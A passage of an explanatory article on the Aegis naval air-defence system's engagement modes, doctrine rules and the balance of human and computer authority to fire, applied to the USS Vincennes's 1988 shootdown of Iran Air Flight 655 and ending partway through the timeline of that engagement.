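# The Aegis combat system's engagement modes and the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

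## What Aegis was built to do and who works it

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's officers believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them, but the ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing the whole way. People still disagree about whether the crew, the equipment or the shortage of time explains the discrepancy.

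Suspicion first fell on the equipment. Navy leaders feared for the reputation of Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, according to Time's *blaming men not machines*, but the first leaked findings of the official inquiry blamed the sailors who had read the data. The inquiry also contradicted the initial public account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, reported that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

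### An answer to massed missiles

Aegis links a phased-array radar, a set of computers and a ship's missiles into one air-defence system. The Navy's first ship-launched anti-aircraft missiles were Talos for long range, Terrier for medium range and Tartar for smaller ships. They barely worked together because separate programmes had produced them (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). According to Defense Media Network, the Navy came to think these missiles were unreliable and easy to jam, and expected a large attack to overwhelm them. The spread of anti-ship cruise missiles then made the problem worse.

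In 1981, Phillips showed in *Battle Group Operations* that a missile that starts 100 nautical miles away and flies at Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, arrives in about three minutes. In that time the defenders have to establish a radar track, identify it as a target, judge the threat, decide whether to engage and with which ship, send the order, point a fire-control radar, compute a trajectory, launch a missile, guide it to the intercept, check the result and, if it missed, launch again. A serious attack could force a group of ships to run several dozen of these sequences at once, far more than people can manage by calling out reports and marking plots by hand.

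Rotating radars of the period were also slow, measuring a target's speed and direction only once every 10 to 30 seconds, according to *AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet*, a history by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. A Mach 3 missile covers roughly 5 to 17 nautical miles in that time.

Aegis was designed to protect aircraft carriers and their escorts from saturation attacks, in which more missiles arrive than the defence can handle at one time, according to CIMSEC's *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Index to the Oral History of Rear Admiral Wayne E. Meyer*, who ran the programme, dates the study of proposals for a new system to 1964 and the name Aegis, after the shield of Zeus, to December 1969. According to NSWC PHD's *Aegis Combat System*, engineers designed the launcher, computer programs, radar and displays together, and put the first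 development model aboard the test ship USS Norton Sound in 1973. Aegis entered service on the cruiser Ticonderoga in January 1983. The Vincennes was the third cruiser of the Ticonderoga class.

All of this assumed combat in the open ocean. In Phillips's scheme, carrier fighters meet an attacker between 100 and 300 nautical miles from the ships, ship-launched missiles deal with whatever comes closer, and short-range weapons cover the last 5 miles. The Gulf did not give ships that much room, and the Vincennes first detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, over the runway at Bandar Abbas. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe conceded that working close to an airfield on land can severely reduce the advantages of Aegis, but he blamed geography for that, not the system. Fogarty's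 criticism went a little further. He said that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a contact.

### From radar echo to missile

The Aegis radar, the SPY-1, steers its beams electronically from fixed panels, so it can return to a contact immediately and follow many contacts at once. An ordinary search radar turns its antenna and detects each contact once per sweep. When successive echoes are consistent with one another, the Aegis computers open a track. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) defines a track as the combat system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object". It includes the object's position, velocity, class and type and, if established, whether it is friend or foe. Ideally, each track represents exactly one physical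 object.

The computers that hold the tracks make up the Command and Decision system. They merge reports from the ship's own sensors with data that other ships send by radio link, and they give every track a number that people and machines use to refer to the contact. That number can change. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 over the link as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, had found the same aircraft and reported it as 4131, and the Vincennes then tracked it and fired on it under that number.

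Next, an operator assigns the contact an identity, such as friendly, hostile or unknown, or the computer does so under a doctrine statement, which is a preset if-then rule. Aegis also gives each track a threat value so the crew can turn to the most dangerous contacts first. Someone must then decide whether to engage, and a setting called the engagement mode determines how many of the remaining steps the computer may take without a human order.

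Once the crew has chosen a weapon, the Weapon Control System, another set of computers, works out when to launch and where the missile will meet the target. Aboard the Vincennes, the missile supervisor and the officer in charge of the ship's air defence exchanged requests and authorisations by pressing buttons on their consoles, and the captain turned a firing key.

The Vincennes fired Standard missiles, which the ship guides with course corrections for most of their flight. For the last few seconds, a separate narrow-beam radar called an illuminator lights up the target, and the missile homes on the reflection. Older ships had to keep a fire-control radar on each target for much longer and carried only two to four of them, which limited how many attackers they could fight at once. Aegis needs an illuminator only at the end, so it can share a few among many missiles.

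The data tapes show how fast this last part of the chain runs. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the key was turned at 06:54:05 Greenwich time. The first missile left its launcher 17 seconds later, and the intercept came 21 seconds after that. Eight seconds after the intercept, the system assessed a kill and reported it to the air-defence console.

Standing orders in the Gulf listed locking on with fire-control radar as one way to warn an aircraft that ignored radio calls. Many warplanes carry a receiver that alerts the pilot to the lock, but airliners normally don't, so American crews expected no reaction from them.

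### The combat information center

The crew fights from the combat information center (CIC), a darkened room full of consoles. Seven of its stations are relevant to the shootdown of Flight 655.

| Station | Work on 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|
| Captain (Will Rogers) | Commanded the ship, decided whether to fire, turned the firing key |
| Tactical action officer (TAO) | Ran the surface battle, the surface weapons and the ship's course and speed |
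| Force anti-air warfare officer ("GW") | Sat beside the captain, directed the air picture, advised him on air threats and reported by radio to the task force commander |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) | Worked the ship's own air defence from a console and authorised the missile supervisor's requests |
| Tactical information coordinator (TIC) | Enlisted operator who managed track data and reported it over the internal voice net |
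| Identification supervisor (IDS) | Enlisted operator who interrogated aircraft by radio and assigned identities |
| Missile supervisor | Prepared and launched the missiles from a console |

Two more operators radioed warnings to aircraft, one on the military distress frequency and one on the international frequency that civil pilots are supposed to monitor.

The ship's standing orders allowed only the captain and the TAO to release weapons. GW, short for the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", could not, but his advice carried great weight because of a change Rogers had made on the way to the Gulf. Rogers put an officer he trusted highly in the GW seat and had him direct the air picture, so that the TAO could concentrate on ships and boats. The U.S. Department of Defense report concluded that this moved the coordination of air defence away from the AAWC and left the AAWC "acting largely as a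 console operator". The change also gave GW a lot to do at once, since he handled air defence for both the ship and the group and talked to the task force commander by radio.

Aegis had automated the plotting and arithmetic that once slowed a CIC, but in the Vincennes these people still worked largely by voice. They sat at separate consoles, wore headsets and spoke on internal nets, including net 15, which was meant for the officers and supervisors who coordinated the fight. A fact about an aircraft might therefore pass through several people before it reached Rogers. The TIC, for instance, would read a contact's range and height from his console and call them out on the net, and GW, who heard him, would give the captain an assessment.

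### Large screens and small ones

The captain, the TAO and GW faced four large screen displays, each 42 inches square. The displays showed a map of the surrounding sea. Each track appeared as a symbol with a line indicating its course and speed. Operators could set the scale from 8 to 2,048 nautical miles, draw in coastlines and air lanes, and attach a tag of up to 24 characters to any track. The large screens could not show an aircraft's altitude as it changed.

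Altitude appeared on the character read-out, a small text screen at each console. When an operator selected, or "hooked," a contact, the read-out listed the track number, identity, position, course, speed, altitude, bearing and range of that contact only, along with any identification codes received from it. An officer could look up at the map and see where an aircraft was heading, but to learn whether it was climbing he had to hook it and compare successive altitudes, or rely on somebody who had.

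### Identification friend or foe

A warship can identify an aircraft by querying it by radio, using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits an interrogation, and a transponder in the aircraft automatically replies with a code (crews call this "squawking"). The replies come in several modes. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, for which air traffic control assigns a four-digit code. A related reply, Mode C, reports the aircraft's altitude. The tower at Bandar Abbas had given Flight 655 the Mode III code 6760.

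A Mode II reply is thus fairly good evidence of a military aircraft, provided that it came from the contact being tracked. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send one. A Mode III reply alone, or no reply, could come from either an airliner or a disguised attacker. American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes I, II and III and sometimes fly along commercial routes, and the Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had sent no replies at all.

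The Vincennes's computers interrogated tracks automatically every minute and recorded each reply under the track's number. The IDS could also interrogate aircraft manually with a separate unit, the remote control indicator, but the system did not always link those replies to a track. When it did not, the IDS had to judge which aircraft had replied.

### What the radar could not tell

Aegis measured an aircraft's position, altitude and speed, but it could not determine the aircraft's type or size. An Airbus A300 is nearly three times as long as an F-14, yet the radar operators in the Vincennes could not distinguish the size of a contact from any angle, according to the U.S. Department of Defense report. Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The label "F-14" appeared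 beside track 4131 on the large screens because an operator had entered it as a tag.

The crew had to infer the aircraft's type from its IFF replies, departure airfield and behaviour, from flight schedules, and from whether the pilot answered the radio. They could also listen for its radar, since different radars have recognisable signals. No American ship picked up any radar signal from Flight 655, but this did not show whether it was an F-14 or an airliner, because an F-14 can fly with its radar switched off and the airliner's narrow weather-radar beam was hard to intercept while it climbed.

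Speed also did little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter. The investigators noted that an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and that Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Flight 655 was flying at 383 knots when the missiles reached it. Fogarty counted altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, but Crowe argued that a plane nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack the ship.

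## How the engagement modes divide authority between crew and computer

Aegis cannot distinguish an airliner from a fighter by radar, so crews write its doctrine statements mainly in terms of range, speed, altitude and heading. They can also include the track's identity as a criterion, if an operator or another rule has already assigned one. The engagement mode depends on which statements the captain has switched on.

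### Doctrine statements

A hypothetical statement might require action on any track that is within 20 nautical miles, below 300 feet, faster than 500 knots, heading almost straight for the ship and not identified as friendly. A missile skimming the waves meets every condition. An airliner at 10,000 feet and 380 knots doesn't meet the altitude or speed conditions, whatever its heading.

The kind of statement determines what the system does next. An identification statement assigns an identity to the track, and an IFF statement makes the system interrogate it. An alert statement warns an operator. An engagement statement starts some or all of the steps needed to shoot the target down.

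If an identification statement labels a track hostile, an engagement statement that covers hostile tracks will then apply to it, so anyone who wants to know what could trigger a launch has to read the two together. Identification doctrine also reflects the crew's expectations about the region. Bath explains that it sets out what further sensor evidence the system needs to identify a contact, given who the likely enemy is and how he is likely to attack.

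The aircraft that an engagement rule covers depend on the identities it specifies. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Calfee, 2003), lists five categories that Navy crews use: friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect and hostile. "Suspect" covers an aircraft that behaves in a potentially hostile way when the crew lacks the data to be sure, and "unknown" covers anything the crew has too little information about. A rule for every track that is not friendly therefore applies to an unidentified airliner, while a rule for hostile tracks does not.

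Crews can also vary the response by place. FAS's *Command, Control, and Communication*, a chapter from a naval weapons textbook, describes combat systems in which operators define zones by bearing and range and set a response for each. The zones can surround the ship or another position it is defending. A captain could, for example, allow a faster reaction toward the open sea than toward a coast with an airport.

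Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of who writes these rules. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, who had earlier commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Months before a deployment, a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis studies the ship's likely missions and the intelligence on the region. The board then drafts doctrine statements for the ship's captain to approve. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though he can delegate that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

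The board groups the statements into packages. Non-saturation packages are for when the crew has time to examine each threat, and saturation packages are for mass attacks. Galluch told Scharre that he would tie his saturation statements to one button, after his crew had tested how they overlapped. A crew can bring up a prepared package in seconds. Galluch said "you're never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless you expect a fight, and he described spending months in the Gulf with everything ready but no doctrine active.

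When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew first switches the doctrine on with the weapons disabled, to see whether local traffic would trigger it. This test can expose a badly written rule. But as Scharre points out, it only shows how the rule behaves in peacetime traffic, and a captain will want automatic doctrine when conditions are no longer peaceful.

### From manual to Auto-Special

Engineers distinguish two arrangements by what happens if the human does nothing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a person as "in the loop" if an engagement goes ahead only when he authorises it, and "on the loop" if it goes ahead unless he aborts it. The Navy calls the second arrangement command by negation. Scharre lists four Aegis settings, with the human in the loop in the first three.

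In manual mode, the radar still tracks contacts automatically, but people take each step toward a launch. Operators choose the track and work out a firing solution (the launch time and intercept point), and someone gives the order to fire. Galluch had his sailors demonstrate this in a simulator. Three of them called out each stage as they finished it, the tactical action officer enabled the weapons, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. The process took well under a minute. The crew can prevent a launch by leaving out any one of the steps.

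Semi-Auto mode requires active doctrine. Once a track is a candidate for engagement, the Command and Decision computers generate part of the firing solution, which cut the time to fire by more than half in the demonstration. A person still makes the final decision, so the system does not launch if no one responds to its recommendation.

Auto SM (for Standard Missile) automates more of the preparation than Semi-Auto does. Scharre does not list the additional steps, but he is clear that a human must still take a positive action before the missile launches. The name is misleading because the system will not fire if the operator does nothing. He does have less to do than in Semi-Auto, and may feel that he is confirming a decision rather than making one.

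In Auto-Special, the computers select any track that meets the conditions of the active statement, assign the weapon and launch. Nobody has to approve the target, so a person who objects has to notice the engagement and intervene.

A ship can be in more than one mode at a time. One doctrine statement can apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, for which the crew may have less warning. Knowing that a ship had "automatic" doctrine active is therefore not enough to tell whether it needed an order to fire, because it may have needed one for an aircraft but not for a missile.

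### Conflicting accounts of the modes

*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), an essay based on research for the book *Wired for War*, also lists four modes but leaves out manual, running from Semi-Automatic through Automatic Special and Automatic to Casualty. In Automatic Special, people set priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Automatic, operators receive the data but the system works without them. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

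Singer's order reverses part of Scharre's. Scharre treats Auto-Special as the most automatic mode, while Singer gives two other modes more autonomy. They also disagree about plain "automatic" mode, since Scharre's Auto SM requires a human act to launch and Singer's Automatic does not.

The FAS chapter summarizes combat systems in general with only three modes. In manual mode, an operator performs each step. In semiautomatic mode, the system does everything up to firing and an operator must close a firing key, although the system may still start jamming and release chaff (clouds of metallic strips that confuse a radar) without him. In automatic mode, the system carries out its programmed decisions, including firing. Scharre's Semi-Auto and Auto SM both fall under the chapter's semiautomatic mode, and his Auto-Special corresponds to its automatic mode.

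"Casualty" probably has a more ordinary meaning than Singer gives it, since the Navy uses the word for damaged or failed equipment. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, requires writers to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic matching of weapons to threats, and then matching "under casualty conditions". It also lists combat system casualties, along with bad weather, jamming and a reduced crew, as things that alter normal performance. Aegis may well have a setting with that name for fighting when some of its computers are down, but the specification does not support the idea that this setting gives the computer the most autonomy.

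Scharre's list has better support. He names his source, an officer who ran the school for Aegis crews, and he watched sailors use each setting in turn. Calfee's thesis, written fifteen years earlier by a serving Navy lieutenant, includes a window for "AEGIS (Auto-Special) Doctrine", so the term was in use by 2003. Singer's essay gives no source for its list. Singer also blames the computer for marking Flight 655 as an F-14, though an operator typed that label, and writes that the crew had "only veto power" while placing the ship in Semi-Automatic, where a launch needs approval. On the Vincennes, people authorised the launch and the captain turned the key. Still, Scharre saw Aegis decades after the shootdown, in a demonstration the Navy arranged, so his list alone cannot establish what the menus offered in 1988.

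### The key and the hold-fire order

Whatever doctrine is active, a launch also depends on a physical switch, which Galluch's crew called the Fire Inhibit Switch. Inserting its key turns on a red light. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and lets the weapons fire. According to Galluch, the launch circuit has no power when the light is red or the key is out. A faulty doctrine statement or a software error cannot cause a launch while the switch is off, so crews can test their rules at sea with real aircraft overhead.

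In manual mode, the key gives permission and a separate button fires the missile. In Auto-Special, turning the key lets the computer fire without anyone pressing the button. During the demonstration, the sailors activated the doctrine and brought up a simulated threat while the light was still red. Nothing happened until Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key. The missiles launched moments later, and the officer immediately turned the key back to red.

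Scharre took this as proof that the crew did not trust the automation and had not given up control to it. That is fair for the way they ran the exercise, in which turning the key was in effect the decision to fire at a target everyone could see. But a crew that expects missiles from several directions cannot keep the ship's weapons disabled until each missile appears, because they would lose the speed they chose Auto-Special for. If the captain leaves the key on green, the crew can still use it to halt all firing, but no one has to consider each target before the ship fires.

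The crew can also act after launch. In American air-defence usage, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, where possible, destroy missiles already in flight, while "cease engagement" stops further launches but lets a missile in the air continue. Galluch had his team abort one of the Auto-Special shots by pressing a button, and the simulated missile vanished from the radar a few seconds later. Unlike the key, the abort button works only if the equipment is working and the command reaches the missile in time.

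### How long a crew has to intervene

Suppose a missile flying just above the waves comes into radar view 15 nautical miles from the ship. It will hit in 90 seconds if it flies at 600 knots, a little below the speed of sound, and in 33 seconds if it flies at 1,650 knots, two and a half times the speed of sound.

The crew cannot use all of that time, because its own missile needs time to reach the target. If the interceptor averages 1,500 knots and must destroy the attacker at least 2 nautical miles away to keep debris from striking the ship, it needs about 5 seconds to cover that distance. The slower attacker would take another 12 seconds to cross those 2 miles, and the faster one about 4. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time and the attacker's remaining travel time from the time to impact puts the latest useful launch at 73 seconds after detection for the slower missile and 24 seconds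 for the faster one.

Scharre's account of the demonstration at Dahlgren gives rough reaction times. Manual mode took "well under a minute", so no more than 60 seconds. Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, to no more than 30 seconds. Scharre gives no figure for Auto SM, which should be faster than Semi-Auto. Auto-Special took "only a handful of heartbeats" by his count, or about 5 seconds.

| Mode | Time to launch | Attacker at 600 knots | Attacker at 1,650 knots |
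|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Up to 60 s | 13 s to spare | 36 s too late |
| Semi-Auto | Up to 30 s | 43 s to spare | 6 s too late |
| Auto SM | Probably under 30 s | More than 43 s to spare | Depends on the exact time |
| Auto-Special | About 5 s | 5 s to stop the launch, then 24 s to destroy the interceptor | 5 s to stop the launch, then 15 s to destroy the interceptor |

In the top three rows, the crew can use the spare seconds to think. A crew in Semi-Auto facing the slower missile could spend 43 seconds checking the track and still shoot the missile down, or hold fire if its doubts remained. It has no veto window because the system does not launch unless the crew fires. In the last row, the system launches without waiting for the spare time to run out, so the crew has the same 5 seconds to prevent the launch in both cases, however far away the target is. Most of the remaining veto window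 comes after launch, while the interceptor is in flight, and an abort uses up a few seconds of it.

These figures make the slower modes look faster than they are, because Galluch's sailors already knew that the track on the screen was a target. Calfee gave the simulated officers in his model up to 15, 20 or 30 seconds to classify an aircraft, depending on whether he had made them aggressive, balanced or cautious. He chose the numbers with air-defence instructors because he could find no experimental data. If 20 seconds is roughly right, adding it puts manual mode past the deadline even against the slower missile and leaves Semi-Auto with 23 seconds to spare. Against the faster missile, classification would use 20 of the 24 seconds available.

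The equipment also uses some of the available time. On the Vincennes, 17 seconds passed between the turn of the key and the first launch. With the same delay, a crew facing the 1,650-knot missile would have 7 seconds to detect, identify and decide. The actual detection range may be longer or shorter than assumed, since air and sea conditions affect how soon a radar picks up a low target. CIMSEC reports that American ships attacked with missiles in the Red Sea had not accounted for important environmental data and were partly surprised as a result.

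The usefulness of a veto also depends on what the officer knows. Five seconds is enough to turn a key or press a button, but hardly enough to hook a track on a 1988 console, compare two successive altitudes, work out that the computer has matched the wrong contact and tell the captain. An officer who intervenes under Auto-Special will usually do so because he was already worried about that track.

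Singer goes further and argues that the right to override often makes little difference, because people defer to a computer they think is faster and better than they are. His main example, Flight 655, supports this poorly, since the Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude and the officers believed something else. His argument applies better to Auto-Special, where doing nothing counts as agreement.

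### Deciding in advance

Automatic fire still depends on a human decision to kill, but people make that decision when they write and activate the rule rather than at launch. Galluch said that the aim in every mode is that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon", and Scharre calls doctrine a way for a captain to delegate decisions beforehand. The captain decides about a class of objects, such as everything low and fast from a certain direction, and the computers apply that decision to each object that fits.

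It therefore matters who wrote the rule. Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot air-defence missile as crews used it in 2003. Patriot operators could choose among a handful of modes, but designers had fixed the rules inside those modes years before, and the operators did not always understand them. An Aegis captain has approved the rules for his own patrol area and has usually spent many years around the system. When Galluch took command of the Ramage, he had served for eighteen years, including on three other ships with Aegis.

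Even so, a captain writing a rule in harbour has less information than an officer looking at a contact. He knows the enemy's missiles and the published air routes, but not which airliner will leave late or whether its pilot will answer the radio. The officer has those details at the moment of launch, provided that the people around him report them correctly. But the captain has weeks to think, colleagues to argue with and a chance to test the rule, and he is not under fire. The argument over automatic fire is largely about which of them will make fewer mistakes, and the answer depends on the kind of attack.

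### Saturation attacks and civil traffic

The argument for automatic fire is based on the saturation attacks that the Navy built Aegis to counter. Galluch thought manual control works well against one or two missiles. But he worried that a watch of ten or twelve people already directing fighters, launching a helicopter and exchanging gunfire with patrol boats "can miss things coming in" when cruise missiles arrive from different angles.

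If four of the 600-knot missiles from the earlier example appear together, a crew in Semi-Auto that handles them one at a time, at 30 seconds each, launches at 30 and 60 seconds and misses the 73-second deadline for the other two. Auto-Special, launching every 5 seconds, could engage all four within 20 seconds. A good crew does better by overlapping its work, and launchers and illuminators would limit the computer, but the gap is still wide enough that a captain who insists on approving each shot may be choosing to let some missiles through.

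Rich Calabrese, who directs surface-ship systems at Lockheed Martin, makes the point more strongly in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know*. He says Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start, and that how much of that autonomy to use depends on how far crews trust it. He now sees "really no time for the operator to be in the loop" and expects people to supervise by negation, with displays showing the reasons or probabilities behind the system's choices. Calabrese represents the manufacturer, and he is thinking of the fastest threats. His argument is much weaker for a contact that takes several minutes to arrive.

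Automatic rules are most dangerous with those slower contacts. For *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed surface warfare officers about the fighting against Houthi forces in Yemen. One of them found missiles easy to recognise from their speed and origin, but said drones "just act like airplanes", and an airplane can be friendly or hostile. A former destroyer commander said that if an unknown track were flying toward an American carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, he would first think it was a Navy F-18 coming home. A rule based on height, speed and heading cannot distinguish that F-18, or an airliner whose route passes over the ship, from an attacker with the same flight path.

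False and swapped tracks make automatic fire more dangerous. The former commander described clutter in the Red Sea that looks like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then disappears. He also said that when a drone and a friendly jet fly close together, the system or an operator sometimes swaps their tracks. If a rule requires only high speed and a closing course, the system could fire at clutter, and after a swap even a correct rule could send a missile at the wrong aircraft. Crews guard against these errors by selecting the contact, checking it and interrogating it again, but this takes up the time that automatic fire is meant to save. Crews can also make mistakes, and the commander feared that sailors who dismiss clutter all day would eventually do the same with a real missile.

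Scharre thinks more automation might have saved Flight 655, since a well-written statement should not have fired at an aircraft that was on a commercial route and answering IFF, and a gun battle does not overload computers. This argument is persuasive if the statement relies on altitude and speed, which the computers had right, but less so if it relies on identity. The ship's screens showed the aircraft as an "Assumed Enemy", and a rule to engage enemy tracks would have acted on the crew's mistake with no further chance for anyone to correct it.

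## The Persian Gulf in 1988 and the seven minutes of Flight 655

An order of May 1988 told American ships in the Gulf to label every track that started in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator on the Vincennes gave Flight 655 that label as it crossed the coast. The label did not depend on anything the crew had observed about the aircraft itself. After the shootdown, General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, decided to have the order corrected. When the order was issued, though, American ships in the Gulf had just been through a year of mines and air attacks.

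### From the Stark to the Fourth of July

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and since 1984 both had attacked merchant ships. Iraqi aircraft fired missiles at tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran retaliated by attacking neutral ships, at first mostly with aircraft and later with small boats carrying machine guns and rockets. Iran attacked 88 ships in 1987, according to the U.S. Department of Defense report. That year the U.S. Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that sailed under the American flag.

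On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 of its crew. The Stark never fired at the aircraft. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains, as Crowe wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings, "do not have to be shot at before responding". A captain still had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. He could fire on an unidentified aircraft if it kept coming after he had warned it away and he judged an attack to be imminent.

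A September 1986 supplement to the rules named suicide attack as the most serious threat and said it would probably come from a craft that seemed to operate in a "normal" manner until the last moment. A captain who took this seriously could not dismiss a contact just because it behaved like an airliner.

In September 1987 the United States sent a notice to the countries around the Gulf. It asked pilots to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, and warned that American ships might fire on aircraft that ignored their calls and behaved threateningly. Crowe complained that few airlines changed their routes.

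On 18 April 1988, American forces attacked two Iranian oil installations in response to an earlier mine strike on the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts, and Iranian warships, boats and aircraft came out to fight. Two Iranian frigates and a missile boat sank or suffered severe damage. Eleven F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during the day, and one kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings until the Wainwright damaged it with missile fire. Most of the fighting took place in the waters where the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 eleven weeks later. Rogers testified that he had the April fighting in mind on 3 July because it showed that Iranian fighters might join a battle between ships.

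Iran then moved at least one F-14, and possibly three, from Bushehr to Bandar Abbas on 25 June. The F-14s flew one patrol a day from there through 2 July, when the USS Halsey had to warn one away. In its message about the move, the task force called it a greater threat to allied aircraft and did not mention ships. The F-14 was built to fight other aircraft, and American intelligence had no record of Iran using it to bomb ships. But other messages that June described Iranian efforts to adapt air-defence weapons for use against ships, and Rogers believed an F-14 could carry such weapons.

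Intelligence officers also warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iraq had just won several battles, and the task force told its ships on 2 July to expect Iranian retaliation. That evening Iranian boats fired rockets at the Danish merchant ship Karama Maersk until the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery drove them off with a warning shot.

### Airliners over a war zone

Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable water. The control centre in Oman alone handled 1,775 airline flights in one week of July. The task force first sent its ships an airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shootdown on Sunday 3 July. The timetable listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 06:20 GMT on Tuesdays and Sundays.

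The ships had little practice speaking to airliners. Of the 150 radio challenges they issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight landing at Dubai to turn. The pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another airliner, and the American embassy had to apologise.

Ships also could not easily ask air traffic control to identify an aircraft. Each ship had one radio for civil frequencies, which it kept on the international distress channel, and retuning it could take more than an hour. The crew of the Vincennes therefore could not quickly call the tower at Bandar Abbas when an unexplained track appeared over the runway there.

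### The ship and its watch team

The Vincennes was new to the Gulf and had never been in combat. It left San Diego on 25 April, five days after receiving its orders, and joined the task force on 20 May. Because of the hurry, it missed two exercises that ships normally completed before a Gulf deployment, although the crew trained on the way, near the Philippines, against simulated air attacks and fast patrol boats.

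Rogers's decision to run the air battle through GW, the officer beside him, also left the AAWC's console to a less experienced man who had not finished the formal qualification for the post. Rogers had nevertheless certified him to stand the watch. Crist judged that the change had been sound when Rogers made it, but concluded that it had removed a second check on what the air-defence operators reported.

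Rogers seldom used his own character read-out. He testified that the operators were better trained to read theirs, and he relied on what they and GW told him. This was reasonable, since GW had served aboard for five years and was fully qualified as an AAWC. But it meant a mistake in GW's summary would reach the captain unless someone else contradicted it.

### The battle with the boats

At about 03:30 GMT on 3 July, 7 a.m. in Iran, the crew of the frigate Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship near the Strait of Hormuz. There were soon thirteen, in three groups. Just after 04:00 the crew heard the gunboats questioning merchant ships by radio and heard several explosions to the north. No merchant ship asked for help, but the destroyer squadron's commander sent the Vincennes north to investigate, and its helicopter went to watch the boats.

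At 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported that a group of boats had fired on them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. The Vincennes had already called its crew to battle stations and now headed for the boats at high speed, with the Montgomery under Rogers's tactical control. (The ship's position and its right to be there later became matters of dispute.)

At 06:39, Rogers asked for permission to fire. His superiors first asked him to confirm that the boats were not leaving, and he answered that they were closing on both ships. His superiors gave permission at 06:41, and the two ships opened fire two minutes later. Rogers said afterwards that he had been ready to break off but changed his mind when the boats turned toward him. He feared a massed, high-speed attack in which small, agile boats would rake the ship's upper works with rockets and gunfire.

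The Vincennes had two five-inch guns, one forward and one aft. At 06:50 a round stuck in the forward gun. The tactical action officer (TAO) put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to keep the aft gun pointed at the nearest boats. The ship heeled sharply, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the CIC. The large screens there flickered, and people could hear the gunfire through the hull.

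Flight 655 had been in the air for three minutes by then. The Vincennes fired 72 shells during the surface battle, which lasted until 07:03, nearly nine minutes after the missiles hit the airliner.

### Seven minutes

Fogarty's team reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings, logs and testimony. The tapes record the time of some events to the second, but the investigators had to estimate when others happened, so remarks placed in the same minute may have been made in a different order.

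Flight 655 took off at 06:47 GMT (10:17 local time), 27 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar detected it at 900 feet and 47 nautical miles. Seven operators selected the track on their consoles within the minute, among them the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor. The computers recorded its Mode III code as 6760, but the identification supervisor and one of the air controllers remembered it as 6675.

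Several operators also recalled hearing that Iranian fighters had taken off. Some thought the news came from the compartment where specialists monitored foreign signals, but the man on duty there denied reporting an F-14. The TIC remembered a "possible F-4". The crew was talking about fighters before anyone had an IFF reply to support the idea.

At 06:48 the crew also challenged an Iranian P-3, a military patrol plane about 64 miles to the west. The plane's crew answered that they were on a search mission and promised to stay clear of the ship. Meanwhile, the IDS checked the airline timetable for the new track. The only flight due out of Bandar Abbas that morning should have left almost half an hour earlier.

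The AAWC ordered the first radio challenge to Flight 655 at 06:49, when it was 40 miles away and passing 4,000 feet. In the same minute another group of boats turned toward the Vincennes, which engaged them with its after gun.

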